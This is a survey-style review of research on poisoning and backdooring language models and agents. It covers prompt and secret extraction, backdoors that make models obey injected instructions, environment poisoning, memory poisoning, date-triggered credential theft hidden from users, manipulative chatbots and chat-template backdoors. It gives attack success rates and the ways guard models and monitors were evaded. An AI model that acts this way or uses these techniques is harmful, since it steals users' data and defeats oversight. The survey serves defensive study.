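They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 fine-tuning examples at a time from a general or financial dataset. Without knowing the opening words of the company's prompts, they recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word. When they knew those words, the highest rate was 94.9%, for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

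Guessing the opening words isn't very hard. The 50 most common words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the prompts in the general dataset and 96.4% in the financial one. But the attack needs many queries. The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each word, or 100,000 for 50 words.

Some of those replies are made up or only partly correct. On average, about 20% to 50% of a reply matched the beginning of a real prompt. Replies that the model repeats are more likely to be genuine, but the attacker can't be certain.

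The alteration didn't reduce the models' scores on general tests. If the backdoor uses a plainly worded instruction, asking the model directly to reveal its training prompts might expose it, but the attacker can use a meaningless phrase instead. In one 7-billion-parameter model, such a phrase recovered 35.9% of the prompts, while a plain request recovered 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from a clean model.

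The attack depends on the company training its model to predict the prompts. The results may also depend heavily on the data, since the backdoored base model in Furukawa and Oprea's tests did worse than their poisoned examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used public instruction datasets, so they showed that private prompts are at risk but did not measure how often an attacker would recover a name or an account number.

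### Code that hides data in the model

Attackers can also tamper with the code that trains or runs a model. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a company that runs someone else's training code on a computer with no outside connection. The code can't send the training data out, but it can hide the data in the model, which the company then publishes or lets others query.

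If the attacker will be able to read the model's weights, the training code can store private data directly in them, for example in their least significant digits, which have little effect on the model's predictions. With this access, Song and colleagues recovered 70% of a 10,000-document training set from a text classifier without reducing its accuracy.

When the attacker has only black-box access to the trained model, the code adds artificial examples whose labels encode the private data. In a two-class classifier, each label represents one bit, so the attacker can later submit the same examples and read the data from the model's answers one bit at a time. The researchers reconstructed 17 complete photos of faces from a model that classified people by gender. This is a form of data poisoning in which the company's own computer creates the poisoned examples after the private data has arrived.

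In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face come with code that the company has to run to load them. They tested code that looks for passwords, phone numbers and similar secrets during fine-tuning and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later retrieves these secrets through ordinary text queries.

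The main tests used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The attack recovered 98.4% of the secrets in programming data, 100% of those in medical conversations, and 99.1% of those in emails. A secret counted as recovered only if every character was correct. The prompt-repeating method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered none when tested on the same task.

Altered weights are fixed before the company's data arrives, and they can affect what the model memorises only through the company's normal training. Altered training code can inspect each example during training and select the sensitive parts, even if the attacker knows only their usual format. It can also train the model repeatedly on a secret that appears only once in the data. In one medical test, removing this repetition reduced the recovery rate from 99.75% to zero. The code can also store a check value with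 each secret, so that the attacker can distinguish real secrets from ones the model has made up.

Differential privacy stopped the attack in the researchers' test, but they point out that malicious code running inside the training process could turn off this protection.

The recovery tests used artificial secrets that the researchers had inserted into public datasets. A separate test on real emails measured only whether the code could locate sensitive passages, and it found about 99% of them. The attack also has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens in the medical data instead of 0.37%, recovery fell to 67% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85% for one with 8 billion.

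The code made training take 13.8% longer and lowered the model's scores on its main tasks by 1.0% to 2.9%. The reported loss stayed close to normal, so a company monitoring only the loss would probably miss the attack.

The table compares the attacks, but their recovery figures aren't directly comparable because identifying a known record is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

| Attack | Access to the finished model | Data recovered | Visible side effects |
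|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Weights; queries were enough only for a simple classifier | Dozens of images and sentences | Lower accuracy; some models break down |
| Changed loss on targets (Wen and colleagues) | Probabilities | Membership of known records, with 87.4% of ai4Privacy targets found at a 1% false positive rate | Little or no loss of performance after full fine-tuning |
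| Adjusted memorisation (Liu and colleagues) | Loss on chosen records | Membership, and some training text | The model comes with recommended training settings |
| Unlearning (Rashid and colleagues) | Loss for membership; text for extraction | Membership, and 177 of 500 news abstracts when the attacker knew the first fifth of each | Perplexity about a fifth higher in one test |
| Repeated prompts (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) | Text | Up to 76.3% of 5,000 prompts without knowing their opening words | None on general tests |
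| Tampered training code (Song and colleagues) | Weights or predicted labels | 70% of 10,000 documents from weights; 17 face photos from labels | Almost no change in accuracy |
| Tampered model code (Li, Zhou and colleagues) | Text | 98% to 100% of planted secrets in the main tests | Slower training and slightly lower scores |

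## Poisoning combined with prompt injection

Prompt injection doesn't require access to a model's training, but the model may ignore the injected instruction. Poisoning can make a model do what an attacker wants much more reliably, but the attacker first has to get data into training, and a backdoor does nothing until its trigger reaches the model. Attackers can therefore combine the two, using poisoned training data to make injected instructions more effective, and injected instructions to put poisoned examples into training data or harmful notes into an assistant's memory.

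### Making a model readier to obey

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, tried to make models more likely to obey injected instructions of any kind. Their attack, PoisonedAlign, adds examples to fine-tuning or preference-training data that train the model to answer an inserted request instead of the original one. Because the model learns a general habit rather than a response to a fixed trigger, an attacker can exploit it later with many different injections.

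The researchers tested five models. For each of the four open ones, they took 1,000 examples from one of two public preference datasets, added 100 poisoned examples and trained the model on the combined set. They then used seven tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, as both the user's request and the injected one, giving 49 pairs. The injections combined several well-known tricks for getting a model to switch tasks.

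Their stricter score, which runs from 0 to 1, counts an injection as successful only if the model does the injected task correctly and doesn't do the user's task. For Llama-3-8B trained on the ORCA-DPO dataset, the average score rose from 0.37 with clean data to 0.70 with poisoned data. This increase of 0.33 was the largest, and increases across the other models and datasets ranged from 0.06 for Falcon to 0.32 for Gemma. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers could train only by ordinary fine-tuning, rose by 0.17 on one dataset and 0.20 on the other.

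The same Llama model rose less, from 0.56 to 0.71, on a looser score that counts the injected task as done whether or not the model also did the user's task. The clean model was already doing the injected task more than half the time, often alongside the user's. Slightly more than half of the 0.33 increase on the stricter score came from the poisoned model no longer doing the user's task.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the change. The poisoned Llama model scored 63.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 63.4% for the clean one. Shao and colleagues also tried BAIT, a scanner that looks for a fixed response built into a backdoored model. PoisonedAlign has no such response, and BAIT scored the clean model 0.9802 and the poisoned one 0.9798, flagging both.

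The poison made up a large share of a small dataset, and the researchers didn't vary the dataset's size, so it is unclear whether 100 poisoned examples would be enough among 100,000, as the fixed count of about 250 documents in pretraining might suggest. They also left to later work any tests against defences designed for prompt injection. They suggest that an attacker could deliver the poison through user feedback, by sending a chatbot prompts with inserted instructions and giving good ratings to replies that obey them, but they didn't try this.

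### How developers train models to resist injection

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give the user's request priority over any instruction in the outside material it reads. One method, StruQ, uses special markers to separate the request from the outside material. A filter removes these markers from the outside material so that an attacker can't fake a new section. The model trains on examples that have an instruction planted in the outside material and a correct reply that answers only the user's request.

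SecAlign also shows the model the wrong reply, the one that obeys the planted instruction. Let *x* be an input with a planted instruction, *y*₁ the reply to the user's request and *y*₂ the reply that obeys the injection. SecAlign adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β × [log(π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂))])

Here π(*y*) is the probability the model gives to *y* as a reply to *x*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the good reply ten times as likely and the bad one a tenth as likely, the bracket is about 4.6 and the loss falls to about 0.49.

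Attackers can sometimes get past markers and trained preferences without any poisoning. *May I have your Attention* (2025) reports that known handwritten injections succeed against StruQ close to 0% of the time, but injections found by computer search succeed about 60% of the time.

### Marking instructions for obedience

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, used a backdoor to get around training that teaches models to resist prompt injection. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned to make the models obey any injected instruction marked with a trigger phrase. They then trained the backdoored models to resist injection, using StruQ or SecAlign and about 20,000 further examples.

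In the phishing task, the injected instruction was to reply with the address of a phishing site. In the other tasks, it was to produce an advertisement, answer an unrelated question, or reveal a password that the developer had told the model to keep secret. Each cell in the table gives two success rates under SecAlign, first for the most successful of five ordinary injection methods and then for a marked instruction.

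| Task | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0.4% / 97.8% | 0% / 98.2% |
| Advertisement | 1.8% / 100% | 1.8% / 50.0% | 1.4% / 100% |
| Unrelated question | 0% / 99.4% | 0.6% / 98.1% | 0% / 90.0% |
| Secret password | 9.6% / 60.6% | 55.8% / 63.5% | 11.5% / 59.1% |

SecAlign almost completely stopped ordinary injections in the first three tasks but had little effect on most marked ones. StruQ did no better in the phishing task, where marked instructions succeeded at least 96.4% of the time. The unrelated questions show that the attacker doesn't have to choose the instruction before training. Unlike with a backdoor that always produces the same behaviour, the attacker can write a new instruction for each web page.

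The password results are less clear-cut. On Mistral, ordinary injections already extracted the password more than half the time, so the backdoor added less than eight percentage points.

The defence probably fails because its training examples contain planted instructions but not the trigger. The formula above rewards the model for ignoring those instructions, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to instructions that carry the trigger. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, safety training that targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted nearly eliminated a backdoor. In the case discussed here, the defenders knew the general kind of attack but not the trigger.

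StruQ training worked as a defence when there were fewer poisoned examples. On Qwen, 500 poisoned examples were about as effective as 2,000, but with 100 the attack's success rate fell to around 70% without any defence and to about 7% after StruQ training. The backdoor is also noticeable, because the models answered the user's own question less than 1% of the time when the input contained a marked instruction. A user who asked for a summary and received only a web address would have reason to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that also completes the user's request.

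This attack requires access to the model twice, first in training and later through something it reads. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger that an attacker has to inject, a rare string of characters hidden in material such as a support ticket or a log file. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts, while a naturally occurring trigger with the same amount of poison worked on 92.7% in their largest agent.

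Injection itself doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the rate was still only 12.5% when the researchers put the rare string directly into the task. The string may have been harder to learn. In one of the agent experiments described below, a trigger made of random-looking tokens worked 8.4% of the time, while a readable passage of the same length worked 98.2%. An attacker may therefore do better with ordinary-looking text, which is also harder for a filter to spot.

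### Injecting poison into an agent's training data

Developers train agents on recordings of other agents at work, as they did for Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. If a recorded agent reads an injected instruction and obeys it, the developer unknowingly trains the new agent to do the same. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls this **environment poisoning**. The attacker needs to control only a web page or tool that the recorded agent uses, not the dataset.

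They compared it with two more direct attacks. In one, direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. In the other, the attacker releases a backdoored base model, which the developer fine-tunes on clean recordings. In all three attacks, the attacker aimed to plant a backdoor that makes the agent send the user's personal details or request to an outside server.

The tests used two standard benchmarks for agents. In τ-Bench, the agent acts as a customer service assistant for a shop or an airline and uses tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. The researchers trained mainly Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 115 shop tasks and 165 web tasks.

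#### How many recordings it takes

Direct poisoning of the shop assistant had a sharp threshold. The training set contained about 4,000 clean examples. Adding 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97.1%. For web agents, which trained on about 45,000 examples, the smallest number with any effect was 225, and 454 produced a success rate of 99.1%. These numbers are of the same order of magnitude as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training set matters more.

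The attack succeeded more often on the larger shop assistants than on the one with 3 billion parameters. With 200 poisoned examples, it succeeded 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time on the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The poisoned agents still improved at their tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of the shop tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after training on clean data, and 35.4% after training with 200 poisoned examples. The paper describes the poisoned models as consistently matching clean ones, which somewhat overstates this result. But a developer without a clean model for comparison would see only a large improvement.

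The malicious action also has to fit in with the task. When the researchers changed the backdoor so that the agent went to the attacker's website instead of sending data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Sending data takes one extra step, and the agent can then carry on with the user's request. This makes data theft harder to notice than the attacks by Chen and colleagues, in which the model abandoned the request.

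#### Is this only prompt injection?

For environment poisoning on τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log compliance checks and put an injected instruction in its output. On WebArena, the attacker hid an instruction in web pages where an agent would read it but a person wouldn't see it. The recorded web agents explored sites without supervision. A language model then inferred what goal each recording might have served, and another kept only the recordings that made sense for that goal. The poison got through both steps and made up 1,242 of about 54,000 web examples. On τ-Bench, it made up 200 of the 4,000 examples.

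After training on these recordings, the new shop assistant sent out customer details in 100% of tests, and the new web agent sent out the user's goal in 91.65%. However, these tests used the same injected instruction that the recorded agents had received. That instruction is an open request for the data, so an unpoisoned agent might obey it too.

Boisvert and colleagues raised and tested this objection. Before fine-tuning, the same injection succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the poisoned recordings raised its success rate by 83 percentage points on τ-Bench and about 51 on WebArena. Prompt injection alone can explain some of the attack's success, especially on WebArena, but not most of it on τ-Bench.

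The before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poison, because the agents learned both the poisoned behavior and their ordinary tasks during training. The web agent completed 0.6% of its tasks before training and 16.3% afterwards, and an agent that is better at using a browser may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instruction. Testing an agent trained on clean recordings with the same injection would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test for environment poisoning.

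Direct poisoning provides better evidence that agents can learn a real backdoor, because its triggers were harmless passages, such as a privacy notice, that contained no instructions for the agent to follow. In principle, environment poisoning could produce the same result if the attacker put both a harmless passage and an injected instruction on the page during recording and later used only the passage. The paper's formal description allows for this, but the experiments used the injection itself as the trigger. They also don't show whether the agents became more likely to follow other injected instructions, as the models in the PoisonedAlign experiments did.

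#### Screening the recordings

An injected instruction in a recording should be easier to find than a harmless passage. The researchers ran four guard models (language models trained to flag unsafe content) on both kinds of poisoned data. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Guard model | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
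|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard was the only guard model that detected much, and only on the web data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer service conversations contain addresses and card details. In these conversations, a transfer of personal details can be theft or part of the job, depending on what the customer asked for, and the guard models judged steps without enough of that context.

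If the developer removed everything AprielGuard flagged from the web data, more than 370 poisoned examples would remain. Removing what GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged on τ-Bench would leave 158, but would also remove half the clean data. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that enough would remain for the attack to work. That is likely on τ-Bench, where 100 directly poisoned examples were enough. It is less certain on the web data, where the attack began to have some effect at 225. The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered data.

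Checking the agent while it worked didn't help much either. Two guard models inspected what the agent read and did, but environment poisoning still succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench. On the web, it succeeded 84.6% of the time with one guard model and 92.7% with the other.

### What later training does to the backdoor

For the attack on base models, Boisvert and colleagues began with heavily poisoned models and fine-tuned them on clean data. They first trained the shop assistant on data with a 50% poison rate, then on up to 5,000 clean examples, of which 70 were airline tasks and the rest were general examples of tool use. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on the airline tasks. They first trained the web agent on data with a 25% poison rate, then on clean data from the same source. Its backdoor still worked every time.

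Those rates are many times higher than an outsider would need or could probably achieve. Souly and colleagues also nearly removed a lighter backdoor with 100,000 clean examples. The result applies best to a dishonest supplier of base models, who can use as much poison as they like.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove a backdoor created with lighter poisoning. The researchers gave a shop assistant trained on 5% poisoned data three rounds of practice on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Its completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during practice, and even if it had, the agent could have sent out the data and still earned the reward by completing the task.

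Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models to send the user's question to an attacker's server and use its reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer testing them would probably have missed it. But the server returned good answers, so the models tended to score higher when they used it than when they answered alone, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent.

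After reinforcement learning on clean data, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of prompts like those in training and on 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones. The attacker did not change the training tasks or the rewards, but the server had to stay online and the developer had to allow internet access during training. The effect also depended on the backdoor's initial strength. When the researchers lowered the fine-tuning poison rate to 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not revive the backdoor.

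#### Injected replies that become habits

The attacker's server can also use prompt injection during this training. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues had the server add an instruction to its answers, telling the model to copy a recommendation for a particular brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its reply. The reply earned a reward because the rest of it was correct, so training reinforced the recommendation too.

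The model later recommended the brand without contacting the server. On 103 questions about 3D printers that were not in its training data, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure code in the model's answers to new questions rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for an unpoisoned model.

Developers commonly exclude the text of web pages and tool replies from the weight updates, as the K2-Horizon team did. This didn't prevent the attack, because the model copied the recommendation into its own writing, which was still used for the updates. The attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which recognised the instruction as an attempt to make it advertise a product and refused to copy the recommendation. But it still learned to send users' questions to the server through a tool that seemed useful.

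### Writing to an assistant's lasting memory

Attackers can also make an injection last without affecting any training, by getting an assistant to save a note that serves them.

Businesses have already tried this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies put them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available.

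All the companies were real businesses, and none of the prompts tried to steal data. The count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft reports that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviours. Still, these cases show that outsiders were trying to plant lasting instructions in ordinary people's assistants, and they needed only one click. Separating the user's request from outside material, as StruQ does, would not have helped, because the prompt arrived as the user's own message.

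#### Why the effect resembles poisoning

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as the user's preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

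They describe memory with two steps. Let *M*ₜ be the contents of the memory after session *t*, *s*ₜ everything that happened in that session, and *x*ₜ the user's request. Then

saving: *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ)

recall: *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*U* is whatever the system does to update its memory, such as extracting facts or merging notes. The function ρ selects the saved material *c*ₜ that the model reads with the new request. If the attacker's text appears in just one session, it can affect any later session through *M*, even if the attacker does nothing more.

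Poisoned training examples influence a model's later behaviour through its weights, much as an injected note does through an assistant's saved memory. In both cases, the affected user may never see the attacker's text, and the model uses what it has learned or saved as if it were legitimate. But a saved note usually affects only one person's assistant, and that person can often delete it from the list of saved memories, whereas nobody can find and delete a single poisoned example in a model's weights.

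However, deleting one note may not be enough. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, when the assistant retrieves the original note, from propagation, when the poison spreads to new entries. For example, an assistant may read the note about invoices, forward an invoice, and then save a record of doing so. That record can prompt the assistant to forward invoices again even after someone deletes the original note.

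To measure these effects, the researchers built 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging, and inserted one poisoned tool reply into each. They tested five memory systems, which store information in different forms, such as linked notes, extracted facts or a graph of people and things. In 31 of the sequences, the memory already held an average of 48 harmless conversations, which might have crowded out the attacker's note. All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the attacker's text to a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

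#### Memories and documents that several people share

When an agent uses the same memory for several users, an attacker can affect the others by poisoning it, as with a poisoned model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which someone without direct access to the memory gets an agent to save misleading examples of reasoning by talking to it. The agent later retrieves these examples while working for somebody else. The attacker got the examples saved 98.2% of the time, and the agent then did what the attacker wanted in 76.8% of cases on average.

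A shared document store, like the one attacked in *PoisonedRAG*, carries the same risk. A false document in a company's store could mislead every employee who asks about its subject.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory can affect not only the advice an agent gives but also how it later handles files, runs code and uses tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. For instance, a filter that inspects incoming emails and web pages can miss an instruction that the agent saved weeks earlier and now reads as one of its own notes.

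## How a compromised model collects data from the people who use it

For a compromised model to leak its users' data, three conditions must hold. The model must have access to sensitive data, something must activate the hidden behaviour, and the data must have a way out to the attacker. The chance that a given conversation leaks is

P(leak) = P(access) × P(activation, given access) × P(way out, given access and activation)

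so a defender who brings any one of these to zero stops the leak.

To limit the harm from prompt injection, Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* limits an agent to two of three similar properties in one session. Both lists include untrusted content because it can carry an attacker's instructions. A compromised model doesn't need those instructions, so an agent that reads only trusted documents could satisfy Meta's rule and still leak private data.

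### What a deployment grants by default

People often install an agent to work with sensitive data. Zhang and Pei (2026) point out in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* that people commonly give agents a memory of earlier conversations, which may hold a user's name, location and contact details. Without stored data, the model can leak only what people type during the conversation, though it can ask them for more.

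The hidden behaviour comes with the model without the company's knowledge, and users often trigger it by mentioning an ordinary topic. The way the model is deployed can also trigger it. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model to steal a secret whenever it had a tool for running commands, so a tester who only chatted with it would have seen nothing wrong. The data stays safe if the trigger never appears, but a company that doesn't know the trigger can't rely on this.

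Many agents can send data out because they search the web or contact other services. Zhang and Pei note that agents people run themselves often have unrestricted outgoing connections, while centrally hosted services with a strict list of approved connections are less exposed. Even if a defender blocks every outgoing connection, the model may still read the data and try to send it. In Haryati and Zychlinski's test, data still leaked after ordinary web traffic was blocked. Restricting the agent's domain name lookups to an approved list stopped the leak, and the refused lookups served as a warning.

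### Stored details sent through ordinary tools

Zhang and Pei built an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant, such as one for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. When a question contains certain everyday words from that field, the assistant answers it but also retrieves what it has stored about the user and sends this to the attacker's server in what looks like a normal web search.

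Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b for three fields, with 2,500 training examples for each trigger. In each setting, they tested the models with 1,000 questions that contained the trigger, using invented user data. The agents fetched the stored details and then contacted the attacker's server 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. The models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%.

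The agents sometimes did this without the trigger. When the trigger had two or more words, they did it on between 0.1% and 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary questions. At 0.3%, a tester who asked 1,000 ordinary questions would have a 95% chance of setting off the behaviour at least once, since 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At 0.1%, the chance would be 63%. But to notice it, the tester would have to give the agent its tools and record how it used them, because the replies would look normal.

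Longer conversations can expose more. The attacker's server returns text that looks like a search result and can steer the agent towards getting missing details from the user. Zhang and Pei estimated how much of a ten-detail profile an attacker could collect this way, assuming that each successful turn exposes up to two new details. After five turns, the attacker would have about 7.8. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps cooperating. When they put the chance of continued cooperation at 75%, 50% and 25% per turn, the estimate fell to 5.2, 2.6 and 0.8 details.

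These estimates are not based on real conversations, and they don't match the paper's formula. The formula adds up 2*p*ᵗ for each turn *t*, where *p* is the chance that a turn succeeds, so a single failure ends the leak. With the success rates Zhang and Pei measured, it gives between 5.2 and 6.1 details after five turns with a fully cooperative user. Treating every turn as an independent attempt gives 2 × 5 × 0.79 ≈ 7.9, which is close to the published figure. In both calculations, the leak grows with the length of the conversation, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

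Filters on retrieved text did not prevent the attack. Two public filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, blocked most server replies that contained overt instructions but let through 81% to 87% of the subtler ones. They also checked only the search results, which arrived after the model had already sent the user's details to the server.

### A backdoor that waits for a date

*SilentCall* trained agents to steal login credentials once the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of conversations about software work. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had the later date and an extra tool call that sent out the credentials.

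In 1,000 test requests with the later date, the agents carried out the theft at least 99.6% of the time, compared with at most 0.6% with an earlier date. Their replies never mentioned the theft at normal settings, and in more than 95% of thefts the agent also made the tool call that the user's request required. When shown the same theft in a conversation, the original 4- and 8-billion-parameter models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies. The agents had therefore learned this omission from training examples whose replies left out the theft. A user who approves tool calls automatically and reads only the agent's summary would miss it.

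No training run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable version of this backdoor, whereas about 100 were enough for the shop assistant that Boisvert and colleagues trained. The attack was also easier to notice when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Only 7 of the 27 backdoored models trained that way kept false activations to 2% or less, compared with 31 of the other 36.

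*SilentCall* reports three ways to catch the attack. The most widely available is to check each tool call before it runs, which requires no access to the weights. A small classifier screened every call in about 4 milliseconds and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which read the conversation and checked whether the user's request justified the call. On 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. It delayed each call by an average of 520 milliseconds.

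All the thefts in this test used the same command, so the monitor might miss thefts that use a different one. In normal use, thefts would be rare, so most alerts would be false. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, 10,000 legitimate calls would produce about 173 false alerts.

Someone with the weights can instead run the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. At the highest temperature tested, the poisoned models attempted the theft on 2% to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger. Models trained only on the clean conversations never did so in 12,000 tries. However, the researchers knew which command to look for.

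The remaining method compares weights. At the smaller model size, the poisoned models' weights were 2.2 times as far from the original weights as those of a clean comparison model. At the larger size, they were about 1.5 times as far. An auditor has to train the clean model in the same way as the suspect one, so the method depends on an honest account of how the suspect model was trained. Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, because the tests did not contain the trigger. The evidence for all these methods comes from one model family, one trigger and one kind of theft.

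### A chatbot that asks

A model with no tools or stored data can still collect information by asking for it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested this in a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined three open models with four sets of instructions. One set was harmless. The other three told the chatbot to seek personal information by asking directly, by helping first and then asking, or by building a sympathetic relationship.

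All three malicious approaches obtained significantly more personal data than the harmless chatbot. More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious version disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of people who received a form offering a more personalised chat in return. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income.

The direct and help-first versions obtained the most data, but people trusted them less and gave them more false answers. The sympathetic version obtained less, but people trusted it about as much as the harmless one and rarely reported giving it false details. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false details, partly by checking answers against the recruitment site's records. Of these, 33 were given to the direct and help-first versions and four to the sympathetic one. An attacker might therefore learn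 more from the sympathetic version, even though it obtains less data.

In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that tried to obtain a particular kind of information from 84 people in China. The most effective version adapted its approach to each user and succeeded in 73.3% of conversations. A version with the same goal but no persuasion strategy succeeded in 32.7%, although the paper elsewhere gives this figure as 20.2%. Participants rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy, though at least one recognised the risk when a chatbot sought an ID number. The researchers counted disclosures without checking whether they were true.

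#### What carries over to poisoned models

In both studies, the researchers steered the chatbots with hidden instructions, not poisoned training data. The findings about people should also apply to poisoned models, because users can't tell what produced a chatbot's words. It is less certain that poisoning could produce the same conversations.

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) shows that poisoned fine-tuning data can make a model behave as if a hidden instruction accompanied every question on a chosen topic. In one test, 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about a politician from 0% to 40%. The same method also made a model insert a chosen line of code into its programs. But the paper didn't test a model that asks for personal data, which would have to keep asking over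 several turns. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, one of the models often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, even though its instructions remained in place.

The studies also didn't test how an attacker would obtain users' answers. The researchers ran the chatbots, so they received every answer automatically. An attacker who publishes a chatbot app could receive them the same way, which is why Zhan and colleagues recommend that app stores audit the apps they list. If the attacker has only poisoned a model that another company runs, the answers go to that company. The attacker would then need the model to have a tool that can send the answers out, or would have to hope that the company trains a later model on the conversations and try to extract the answers from that model.

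### Clean weights with a tampered template

An attacker can also put the backdoor in a model's chat template without changing its weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered templates to add a hidden instruction above the operator's when a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the model received exactly the same text as from the original template. An attacker only needs to download a model, edit its template and upload the copy. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes another attack that hides instructions in the template.

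Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and hardly changed when it was absent. In another test, the models included an attacker's visible link in about 90% of their replies. The link can't collect data from users unless they follow it.

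The researchers repeated the tests for three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run a model. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, because each engine ran the template before the model received the conversation. So switching engines would not have protected users.

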